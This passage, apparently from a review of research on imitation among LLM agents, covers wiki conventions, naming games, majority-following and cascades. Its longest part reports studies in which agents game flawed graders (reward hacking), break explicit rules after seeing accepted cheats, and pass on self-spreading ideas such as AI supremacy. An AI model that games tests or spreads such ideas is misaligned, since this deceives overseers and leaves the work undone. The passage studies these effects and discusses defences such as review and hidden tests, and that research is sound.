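After removing accounts that belonged to people, De Marzo and colleagues had 13,661 edits under 3,099 usernames. Many came from agents that only posted links and had no test to take. The main analysis covers the 1,201 usernames that edited at least one page about a test task. These usernames made 5,929 edits, nearly all between 16 and 22 June. Including the other usernames did not change the conclusions.

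### Choosing a page, a name and a word

For their first edit to a test page, 403 of the 1,201 usernames created a new page and 798 added to an existing one. De Marzo and colleagues looked at both first and later choices of page, comparing each page's share of the 100 most recent lines in the wiki's list of edits with the probability that an agent chose it. The slope was 0.87, where 1 would be exact proportional copying and 0 would mean that a page's share made no difference.

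A page with many recent edits has usually also attracted many agents, so the pattern could reflect popularity instead of visibility. The two can be separated because pages that were popular earlier drop off the list. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, agents were about eight times as likely to choose a page with ten lines on the list as one with a single line. Among pages with similar numbers of lines, the probability of choosing a page rose by a factor of 2.3 once it had a few past writers, then stayed flat up to fifty writers.

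Visibility alone can still produce a few very popular pages, because every edit puts a page back at the top of the list. De Marzo and colleagues simulated agents that created a new page 26% of the time, the rate in the data, and otherwise picked a random line from the last 100. In the simulation, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 usernames, compared with 3.1% on the wiki.

Agents also had to choose a username, and most built one from capitalised pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The 1,201 names contain 4,128 pieces in total, but only 256 different ones. If a fifth of the last 30 names included "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it. De Marzo and colleagues fitted newcomers' choices to the last 30 names and the 30 before them together, and the coefficient was 0.83 for the recent names and 0.19 for the older ones.

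For names, the researchers used the neutral model, in which agents copy at random and occasionally invent. With a 7% chance of inventing each piece, the simulation produced 252 different pieces, and the most common appeared in 477 names, compared with 432 on the wiki. The match on these two numbers is weak evidence, because the researchers chose 7% to fit them. But the simulation also reproduced the rest of the popularity curve, and 7% is close to the actual rate, since 6% of the pieces in the real names had not appeared in any earlier name.

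The last choice De Marzo and colleagues studied was how to word a note. They looked at 17 conventions, each with two competing forms. Some were names agents had coined on the wiki, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question. Others were near-synonyms, such as "deadline" and "horizon", or typographic habits, such as writing "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed". They compared the form first used under each username with the forms already on the page. The slopes for this comparison were 0.94 for coined names, 0.86 for typographic habits and 0.79 for near-synonyms.

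In 348 cases, most earlier uses on the page had one form, while most of the last 30 uses across the wiki had the other. Agents followed the page in 72% of them. When the page's form differed from one the same username had used before, agents followed the page 77% of the time for near-synonyms and about half the time for coined names and typography.

### A formula for copying and habit

An agent sometimes writes a form that it can't see on the page, because the underlying model tends to write that way. De Marzo and colleagues include this habit in their formula:

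probability of writing form A = a + (1 − a − b) × s.

Here s is form A's share of the earlier uses on the page. The number a is the probability of writing A when only B is visible, and b is the probability of writing B when only A is visible. These two numbers are called floors because neither form's probability can fall below its own. If both floors are zero, the formula becomes proportional copying.

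An agent that saw only "#4" on a page still wrote "R4" 5% of the time, so the floor for "R4" is 5%. The two floors for coined names add up to 9% on average, which would make the floor for "#4" 4%. If three quarters of the uses on a page are "R4", the next agent would then write "R4" with probability 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.75 = 73%. The probability is 5% if none are "R4" and 96% if all are.

The floors are higher for forms the model would produce anyway. An agent that saw only "confirmed" wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. The floors for typographic habits add up to 28% on average, compared with 23% for near-synonyms.

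### How the first writer steers the rest

When the floors are low, the first use on a page influences later uses for a long time. Suppose one page begins with "R4" and another with "#4", and every later agent follows the formula. The table shows the average share of "R4" on each page as the uses add up. It also shows the equivalent shares for "CONFIRMED", with both floors at 14%.

| First use on the page | Share measured | After 10 uses | After 100 uses |
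|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | R4 | 93% | 86% |
| #4 | R4 | 9% | 18% |
| CONFIRMED | CONFIRMED | 78% | 65% |
| confirmed | CONFIRMED | 22% | 35% |

The floors pull both "R4" pages towards the same share, 5/(5 + 4) = 56%, but so weakly that the pages are still 68 percentage points apart after 100 uses. For "CONFIRMED", the gap is 30 points. The model's own habits therefore limit how much an early writer can influence its typography, but a newly coined name can follow whichever form someone uses first.

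As a result, each page of the wiki is fairly uniform but differs from others. Two uses of a convention were on average 19 percentage points more likely to take the same form if they were on the same page than if they were on different pages. De Marzo and colleagues combined the formula with their simulation of how agents chose pages, and got a difference of 15 points. On a page with no uses of either form, their simulated agents followed the last 30 uses on other pages, so a new page tended to start with whichever form was common at the time.

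Anyone can steer such a group by writing early on the pages that others will read, without access to the models or their instructions. An edit made during a quiet period is especially effective because it stays near the top of the list until the next agents arrive. No agent on the wiki had any memory from before its own test, whereas some members of a human group would remember how people wrote before the new convention. De Marzo and colleagues worry most about new procedures and claims about the right answer, because agents have no habits of their own that would help them resist these. This concern goes beyond the measurements, which cover coined names but not claimed answers.

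### What the wiki records leave open

In most of the choices, no option was better than the others. "R4" is no more useful than "#4", so an agent loses nothing by copying the visible form, and everyone benefits if notes are easy to read. The study therefore doesn't show that agents ignore quality when they can see it. In the bandit experiment by Jha and colleagues, where agents could see rewards, the options that GPT-OSS agents copied were nearly always better than their own.

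An agent's choice of page mattered because it needed the page about its own test, and this could also explain the slope of 0.87. Agents with the same test worked at about the same time, so pages about that test would fill the recent list and also be the ones newcomers needed. Similarly, "OECD" became popular in names on 20 June, but it is also one of the data sources in the tests, so agents may have taken it from their own questions. The evidence from wording is stronger, because a test's subject gives an agent no reason to prefer "R4" to "#4".

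The study has no record of what agents read, and its usernames don't correspond exactly to agents, since some agents changed names and some generic names had several users. De Marzo and colleagues argue that renaming can only make copying look weaker than it was. But it can also make copying look stronger, because an agent that returned to the same page under a new name and kept its old wording would look like a newcomer copying the page.

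*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) shows how easily an analysis of the same data can go wrong. Murtuza tested whether different agents edited the same page within 24 hours of each other more often than expected by chance. He counted such pairs of edits, then repeatedly shuffled the usernames at random and recounted. The first attempt seemed to show strong coordination, because the probability of getting a result at least that extreme by chance was only about 0.0005. But an earlier step had already removed every pair in which one agent followed itself, so all 2,286,667 pairs came from different agents.

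The corrected test gave the opposite result. Different agents made 88.55% of the pairs, significantly less than in the shuffled data, because agents often edited a page several times in a row. Yet 31.6% of all edits contained words typical of messages between agents, such as "relay", "cohort" or "confirmed". The timing of edits is therefore weak evidence about whether agents influenced one another, and finding out requires examining the text of the edits.

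### Conventions that nobody chose

In an experiment, researchers can control exactly what each agent sees. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each game, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five games, including its partners' choices, but its instructions didn't mention a group.

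Each group ended up using a single letter. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. No agent was trying to get the whole group to agree. An agent usually switched to its partner's letter after a mismatch and kept its own after a match, so any letter that gained a lead was likely to extend it.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. When they showed a model the instructions, it identified a coordination game, recommended repeating any choice that had worked and predicted rapid agreement. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models they questioned described a game against one partner. If every agent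 had kept its first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. The reply is convincing about how the groups reached agreement, but it can't rule out that the models learned to adapt to their partners this way in training.

#### Biases that appear only in groups

Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference in their first choice. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents reacted to their memories. When the only letters were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which is consistent with no preference, and 56.3% of the time by the third.

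The difference came from agents that had failed twice to match their partners. An agent that played M and met Q, then switched to Q and met M, went back to M 85% of the time. In the reverse case, an agent that started with Q went back to Q only 45% of the time. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would not reveal this difference, but in a group it gives M a small advantage that grows as agents keep meeting.

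*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tested how such biases depend on group size. The researchers measured how likely each model was to choose either of two words for every possible state of its memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African" as labels in the game, but groups of 3 agents settled on "African" 60% of the time. This rose to 72% for groups of 10, 98% for groups of 100 and 100% for groups of 1,000.

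Groups can also reverse the preference of individual agents. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups running two of the models settled on one word and groups running the other two settled on the other.

In small groups, a lucky early match can decide the outcome. Luck averages out in large groups where anyone can meet anyone, so the outcome depends on how the model reacts to its memories. The wiki had thousands of agents, but early luck probably still mattered because they spread their edits over more than 4,000 pages and followed whatever was on the page they were editing.

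### Following the majority

Agents in the naming game saw one partner at a time. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, instead showed each agent a list of every other agent's current choice between two meaningless options. The agent then chose again, without any instruction to agree. For nearly all the models, one formula described the result:

probability of choosing the first option = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)].

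Here m is the first option's share minus the second's, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is zero, agents choose at random. Suppose 60% of agents hold the first option, so m is 0.2. With β = 1, the next agent chooses that option about 60% of the time, so copying is almost exactly proportional. With β = 3.75, the probability rises to 82%, which is strongly conformist.

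A group with β below 1 keeps drifting around an even split. To agree completely in a reasonable time, a group of N agents needs a β above about ½ ln(N), which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. With most models, β also falls as the group grows, so each model has a limit on the group size at which agreement is practical. That limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. The version published in *Science Advances* in 2026, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, also puts the limit for advanced models above 1,000. These models are all old, and newer ones may follow majorities even more closely, since β tended to be higher in more capable models.

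These agents were conformist, while those on the wiki copied roughly in proportion to how common each choice was. The difference may arise because the first group saw a complete list, which makes the majority obvious, whereas agents on the wiki had to notice scattered examples in other agents' notes. The wiki researchers also had to guess which examples an agent had read, and wrong guesses would make strong copying look weaker.

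De Marzo, interviewed in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), described the setup as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". Like the wiki study, it can't show what agents do when one option is better. Dolan also describes a later experiment with correct answers, in which models compared the lengths of lines and did similar visual tasks. Alone, they were right every time. When the instructions said that a group had picked a particular answer, which was in fact wrong, the models began to pick it too, and did so more often if the group was described as scientists or judges. So a visible majority can sometimes outweigh the evidence, even when an agent can judge that evidence for itself.

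### Stubborn minorities and lasting majorities

A few agents that never change their choice can switch a whole group to it. After a group had agreed on a letter in the naming game, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other letter. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B, or about one agent in a group of 48, to 67% with Llama 2 70B. This share depended on which letter the group was using, because a letter that tended to win when agents started with no history was harder to replace. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any stubborn agents. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

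De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied what happens when the majority and the agents' own preference conflict. They gave nine models 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on subjects from immigration to cats and dogs, and added a preference h to the formula:

probability of choosing the first option = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

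For example, when β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group chooses the first option 69% of the time, so a group that starts evenly split will settle on that option. But if everyone starts with the second option, each agent has a 4% chance of switching to the first. About 94% of the group stays with the second option, even though every agent leans towards the first. If h is 0.3, an agent in an evenly split group chooses the first option 77% of the time, and this stronger preference is enough for the whole group to leave the second option even if everyone starts there.

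With Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs could leave a group stuck on an opinion it would not have reached from an even split. The figure was about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for a small GPT-5 model. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call a group stuck in this way misaligned, though its opinion need not be harmful or wrong.

A group can also keep an opinion it adopted from temporary members after they leave. In one test, researchers added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones running Gemma and later removed them. The ordinary agents kept the stubborn agents' opinion, although they had no memory of earlier rounds and saw only that most of the others held it. When the ordinary agents already had a strong preference, as with renewable energy over fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. In some other cases, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of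 the group were enough to cause a lasting change.

The agents in this experiment had only their own leanings and a list of the other agents' choices to go on. A group using a slow batch size would find it easier to switch, because any agent could time a run with a different setting. But an agent would still have to try one, and the others would have to give its measurement more weight than the majority's choice.

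## How cheating spreads from agent to agent

An agent can use its own measurements to overrule a mistaken majority only if it measures the right thing. Most agents judge a strategy by the score it gets from a grader, such as a set of tests or a scoring program, and graders have flaws. Exploiting a flaw to earn a passing score without doing the task is called reward hacking. Agents that copy whatever scores well will copy these cheats too.

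Flawed graders are common. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) checked 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work through the command line. Given only the task description, leading models could cheat the grader in 323 of them, or 16%. How often an agent cheats unprompted depends on its model. Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that offered shortcuts, and cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

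### Why copying favours a cheat

In the image task, suppose every agent uses batches of 64 and scores 1.5, and then one agent finds a way to score 3.0 without compressing the images properly. Under proportional imitation with s = 0.4, an honest agent that sees this score copies the cheat with probability 0.4 × (3.0 − 1.5) = 60%, compared with 20% for the larger batch size, which raised the score from 1.0 to 1.5. Starting from 1% of the group, the cheat would spread to more than half of the agents in 10 rounds, while the larger batch size would take 25.

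Re-running the result doesn't expose the cheat as it would a lucky score, because the cheat exploits the same flaw in every run and scores 3.0 again. Bandit agents that block peers for bad advice would trust the cheater and might block honest peers, whose settings score lower. If the task is too hard for any honest solution to pass, the cheat is the only strategy with a passing score.

### What one accepted cheat does

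Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this kind of copying in 17 experiments, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round. The tasks came from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a set of programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer, so every correct program fails it. The instructions forbade any attempt to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete a task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, but it could not pass.

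Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each submission as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated.

The increase came from telling teams, in one added sentence, that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. When single agents received the same sentence, 44% cheated. When Vaid removed it from the instructions of team agents with an empty record, only 6% did.

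Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of this gap may have arisen because each team produced its own record, and a problem that led one agent to cheat may have led its teammates to cheat too. Later experiments avoided this by giving agents records that Vaid had prepared. With no cheat in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents and 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated. One accepted cheat raised these rates to 96%, 58% and 86%, and three raised them to 100%, 68% and 94%.

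Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. About 80% of all the agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna, so most of the exact percentages describe that model.

### Rejections and warnings

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying surprisingly little. Most agents copied a cheat labeled "rejected". In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record alongside the reviewer's verdicts, and 34% of the agents that saw them cheated anyway.

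The table shows how other changes affected GPT-5.6 Luna agents that had a cheat in view:

| Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent's note in the record, above its own code | 96% | 93% |
| No labels on the submissions | 96% | 88% |
| Note that the test is known to be faulty | 95% | 81% |
| Line stating that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| One warning in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
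| Two warnings in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 76% | 3% |

The chat warnings named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. They worked far better than the note in the record, but only if they arrived before the cheat was accepted. In a direct comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, and 82% cheated after the same warning about an accepted one. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat made no difference.

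An agent that had seen an accepted cheat was also more likely to cheat on its next problem, even though the record for that problem was empty. When the conversation continued, 70% of such agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The tendency therefore carried over mostly through the conversation and only slightly through the notes.

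### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent worked on one problem for several rounds and saw the latest code from six neighbours. No submission had a label. One agent in each network was instructed to cheat every time, and another 64 always submitted correct code. The remaining 191 were free to choose.

On one problem, the share of these free agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none. Cheating reached 34% of agents in randomly linked networks and 26% in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of one another. The experiment was too small to show whether this difference was real. When the 64 honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%.

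The planted cheater can't have prompted all the cheating in the first round, because only six agents could see its code and about 21 of the 191 cheated. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none of those with an empty record did. Seeing honest work fail can apparently lead some agents to cheat before they have seen anyone else do it.

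On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated (this total counts each agent once per round). Whether a cheat spreads through a network evidently depends on the problem, and two problems are too few to show which result is typical.

### Code, plans and shared memory

Agents in the teams and networks saw cheats for the same problem they were trying to solve. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested whether agents that had seen a cheat on one problem would use it on others. They first trained two small open models to cheat habitually, using documents about testing software and then rewards for passing a flawed grader. The documents described cheating as misbehaviour, but the models learned to cheat anyway. Agents given only one of the two kinds of training passed on almost no cheating.

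Fourteen other models then worked on 163 difficult programming problems. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained a known cheating method, passed the flawed grader and failed a stricter check. A cheat could reach the other models in three ways: as passing code from other problems, as a written plan for the current problem, or through a shared memory of past submissions and results. The table gives the percentage of cheats when the source was the agent based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B:

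| Model that received the cheat | Five code examples | Plan, one attempt | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 13.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2% | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 0.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | not tested | 0.0% |
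| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% |

Llama and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely picked up the cheat from code but carried it out more often when it came in a plan. This may be because an agent is assigned a plan but can ignore example code. With an honest planner, neither model ever cheated.

The kind of cheat mattered too. The other source agent, based on Gemma-3-12B, relied on a different cheat, which Gemini 3.5 Flash copied only 14.3% of the time. Hu and colleagues suggest that this cheat looked unrelated to the problem, while the first looked like useful supporting code.

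GPT-5.5 became less resistant to cheating when its first attempt failed and it could try again after seeing the test results. With ten examples in view, it cheated in about 25% of these cases. A test that measures only first attempts would miss this.

#### Chains that outlast the first cheater

To see whether cheating would continue without its source, Hu and colleagues arranged agents in chains of six. The first agent received code from the habitual cheater, and each later one received code that passed the tests from the agent before it. All six ran the same model, and nobody removed the cheats. Across all problems, honest solutions usually replaced the cheats. On hard problems, which the model solved in at most half of its attempts without help, cheating continued to the end of several chains.

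In chains running Gemini 3.1 Pro, a cheat that began with the Gemma agent became more common. The agents added comments justifying it, which grew more frequent and more persuasive. When other models received code from the sixth agent instead of the original source, Qwen3-235B's copying rate rose from 12.1% to 66.9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 14.3% to 50.9%. The cheat had therefore become easier to pass on, though no one had selected it for that.

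### When a rare cheat grows

Hu and colleagues derived a formula for whether a rare cheat grows or dies out along a chain. Let x be the share of cheats among the submissions that passed the flawed grader. The next agent sees k of these submissions, drawn at random. The formula also needs two probabilities:

- θ₁ is the probability that an agent cheats when exactly one of its k examples is a cheat.
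- u₀ is the probability that it passes without cheating when none of them is.

When x is small, the probability that an agent sees exactly one cheat is about kx, and seeing two or more is so unlikely that the formula can ignore it. About kxθ₁ of all attempts therefore produce a new cheat. Nearly all other agents see only honest examples, so about u₀ of all attempts pass honestly. Dividing the cheats by the passing submissions gives the new share:

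new share ≈ kθ₁x/u₀ = R·x, where R = k·θ₁/u₀.

The propagation factor, R, is the number by which a rare strategy's share is multiplied at each step. Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. The derivation assumes that agents cheat only after seeing cheating.

Suppose agents see five examples (k = 5) and copy a lone cheat 10% of the time (θ₁ = 0.1). If 1% of the passing submissions are cheats, about 50 of the next 1,000 attempts are made with a cheat among the examples, and 5 of those copy it. If honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, about 400 honest solutions also pass, and the share of cheats rises to about 1.2%. If they succeed 80% of the time, about 800 pass and the share falls to 0.6%. The exact factors per step are 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Over ten steps, a very rare cheat would become about nine times as common with the first factor and fall to less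 than 1% of its original share with the second.

The same readiness to cheat can have opposite results, depending on how often honest work succeeds. The tasks in the Vaid experiments were close to a worst case because no correct program could pass. This made u₀ practically zero and left no accepted honest solutions to dilute the cheats.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.40 when the cheat came with a justification, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.44 to 6.34. Without a justification, R was below 1. They then tested the formula by mixing extra honest solutions into the chains. The formula predicted that cheating would stop growing once these made up about 53% of the candidates. Cheating grew with no extra solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. At 69%, all three chains had stopped passing on cheats by the third agent.

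A factor below 1 guarantees decline only while a cheat is rare. Once cheats are common, an agent may see several at once and be more inclined to copy them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra were more inclined to copy when they saw three cheats instead of one.

### What code review achieved

Reviewing work before it is shared can reduce the propagation factor, R. If a reviewer accepts a fraction a of cheats and a fraction b of other passing work, R is multiplied by a/b. A reviewer that accepts 30% of cheats and 90% of other passing work would reduce an R of 1.25 to 0.42, and the cheat would die out. The same reviewer would reduce an R of 3.40 to 1.13, so that cheat would still spread.

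Hu and colleagues tested code review in a setup with a cheating planner and honest coders. When coders had to check their own work before submitting it, every model cheated less, but most still cheated sometimes. Separate reviewers blocked most cheats. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the flawed grader, so reviewers probably do better without that information. When reviewers sent back their objections and the coder tried again, several reviewers reduced delivered cheats to zero or nearly zero.

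Reviewers strict enough to let almost no cheats through also rejected some correct solutions. In a chain, these rejections remove some of the honest work that would otherwise dilute the cheats, which is why the formula includes b.

The formula assumes that rejected code never reaches the next agent. In Vaid's experiment with an AI reviewer, rejected cheats stayed visible, and a third of the agents cheated. A reviewer that only labels rejected code may therefore be much less effective than one that keeps it out of the record. Vaid leaves open whether removing rejected cheats would stop the spread.

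Coordinators can also favour cheating without copying it. When Hu and colleagues let an agent assign tasks to others based on their past results, several models chose the habitual cheater more often than an honest version of the same agent. Agents that had to combine four candidate solutions into one sometimes kept a cheating solution when no honest candidate had passed, but almost never when one had.

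### Why the studies rank models differently

The most resistant model in Vaid's study came from Anthropic, and the OpenAI models all copied cheats. In Hu and colleagues' study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never copied code on its first attempt, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so more than 70% of the time. The studies had no commercial model in common, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Claude Opus 5 copied much less than Opus 4.7, so a low rate for the still newer Opus 5.5 fits the trend. *ImpossibleBench* also reports that newer Claude models cheated less than an older one when working alone, and that OpenAI's models improved less.

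The instructions also differed. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and permission to give up, so the experiments measured whether a model would break a stated rule. The coders that Hu and colleagues gave examples to had no such rule. A model that obeys stated rules but does not infer unstated ones could do well in the first study and badly in the second.

Skill at the task also affects the rankings. Hu and colleagues counted a cheat only when the program failed the stricter check, so a model that solved a problem could not count as cheating on it. GPT-5.5 may have a low cheating score partly because it solved problems honestly, which would explain why it cheated more when its first attempt had failed. A weak model may also have a low score because it can't make the cheat work. Inability doesn't explain the behaviour of Claude Opus 5.5, which identified and reported the faulty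 test every time.

Neither ranking reliably predicts how a model will behave in a different group. Tests of single agents aren't reliable predictors either, because GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate rose from 7% when it worked alone to more than 90% when it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

### Ideas that carry instructions to spread

Cheats spread because they earn a score. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that earn no score but include a request to pass them on. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to AI supremacy over people. A language model wrote several versions of each idea, and the researchers repeatedly selected the versions that spread best and made new variations of them.

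In teams of six coding agents, one agent started with an idea and could only send messages. Harmless ideas generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could contact only one teammate, its idea rarely reached the rest.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested chains in which two agents met briefly, lost all memory of the conversation and kept only their files. Some ideas lasted for ten meetings in a row. Many changed as agents retold them, like the texts in the telephone-game experiments, and kept little of their original content. An idea that takes hold in a quarter of meetings can spread through a large network only if each agent that holds it meets more than four others. This is the same threshold as R = 1, with the number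 of meetings in place of k.

A short warning nearly stopped the spread. It told agents to be wary of ideas that promote their own spread and not to comply with any request to do something and pass it on. The researchers then tried to breed versions of the idea that could overcome the warning. In 15 generations and more than 150 attempts, all against Claude Haiku 4.5, none got past the first agent that received it. Some warned agents persuaded the sender to delete the idea from its files.

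On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers found about 2,000 posts meant to start a chain of copying between agents, but no clear case where one succeeded. Most of the copies came from a few accounts, and when those accounts stopped posting, the others soon stopped too.

The rule against cheating in Vaid's instructions was also a kind of warning, but it failed once agents saw an accepted cheat. One reason may be that a self-spreading idea must include a request to spread it, which an agent can recognise, whereas a cheat is just code that passes, and an agent can spread it unintentionally by submitting its work. The approval of the cheat also contradicted the rule, while nothing in the chains contradicted the warning about self-spreading ideas.

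### Permission or method?

An accepted cheat gives other agents a working method and a sign that using it is allowed. Vaid considers permission the better-supported explanation for why cheating spreads. Agents copied identical code far more often when it was labeled "accepted", and they often wrote in their reasoning that they did so because it had been accepted. A sentence about acceptance increased cheating even when agents had no cheat to copy.

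*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) provides evidence from a task in which agents could cheat without being shown how, by choosing a cheaper supplier. Twelve models acted as purchasing assistants that were legally required to use certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. News of what had happened to other agents, such as a fine or a lucky escape from an audit, led to large failures of compliance in all twelve models.

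But permission can't explain why most agents copied a cheat with the label "rejected". Four results for GPT-5.6 Luna give a rough idea of how much each factor contributes:

| | No cheat in view | Cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of acceptance | 6% | 64% |
| Sign of acceptance | 44% | 96% |

The figures come from different experiments by Vaid, so small differences between them mean little. But seeing a cheat with no sign of acceptance raised the cheating rate by 58 percentage points, compared with 38 points for a sign of acceptance alone. Some of those 58 points may reflect permission, because a teammate's cheat also shows that others break the rule. When lone agents saw a cheat with no author or label, the rate rose only from 7% to 20%. However, the experimenters may have written a less tempting cheat for that test, since agents in a later experiment copied cheats by other agents in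 57% of cases and cheats by the experimenters in 13%.

Correcting the label on a cheat isn't enough, because other agents get the method from it as well as permission to use it. A group therefore has reason to hide the cheat too. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would keep the cheat from being approved in the first place. It would also give honest solutions a chance to score higher than the cheat, provided the hidden tests don't have the same flaw.

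## Why agreement among agents can hide a shared error

Like hidden tests, a second agent may share the first agent's mistake. Agents may agree because they received one observation several times, deferred to agents that chose earlier, or run similar models that make mistakes on the same questions.

### One observation counted twice

Suppose A times the image program once and finds that batches of 64 run faster than the current setting. Runs are noisy, but this result is four times as likely if the larger batches really are faster as if they aren't. An agent that started with even odds should now be 80% confident.

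A tells B and C its result, and both pass it on to D. If D mistakes the two reports for results from separate runs, it multiplies the odds by four twice, gets 16 to 1 and becomes 94% confident. D then sends A its odds. If A treats them as new evidence and combines them with its own 4 to 1, the odds rise to 64 to 1, or 98% confidence, although the program has run only once.

D would have been right to be 94% confident if B and C had each timed the program. D can't distinguish separate runs from repeated reports of one run unless every report carries its origin, such as "agent A, run 1". B's and C's messages then have the same label, so D stores one run and stays at 80%. When the report returns to A, A recognises its own run and changes nothing.

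Labels only help if agents forward their observations as well as their conclusions. A figure like "94%" doesn't show which runs went into it, and a language-model agent that summarises a message may drop the label. Labels also don't reveal a common cause behind different runs. If A's and B's machines have the same faulty clock, their runs have different labels but the same error.

### Cascades

In 1992, the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that a group can settle on the wrong choice even if every member reasons correctly. In a simple version, agents choose in turn between two settings, one of which is better. Each agent runs a private test that is right 70% of the time, and can see earlier agents' choices but not their test results. If its evidence is evenly balanced, the agent follows its own test.

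The first agent follows its test result. The second does too, because a result that contradicts the first agent's choice only balances the evidence. Later agents can therefore infer both results from the first two choices. If the results match, the third agent has two results on one side and at most one on the other, so it makes the same choice whatever its own test shows. The fourth agent learns nothing new from that choice and does the same. This is a cascade, in which every later agent copies and the group learns no further test results.

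The first two tests are both right with probability 0.7² = 49% and both wrong with probability 0.3² = 9%. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next two agents are in the same position as the first two. The probability that the group ends up in a wrong cascade is therefore

0.09/(0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 16%.

The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer stays at 16% whether 100 or 10,000 later agents copy the earlier ones. If 101 agents each voted according to their own test, without seeing the other votes, the majority would be wrong about once in 77,000 votes.

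Agents in a cascade benefit from copying, unlike those that followed a majority between two meaningless options. Copying raises each agent's chance of being right from 70% to 84%. But later agents learn nothing from a copied choice, so an agent that finds 1,000 others using one setting should still be only 84% confident in it.

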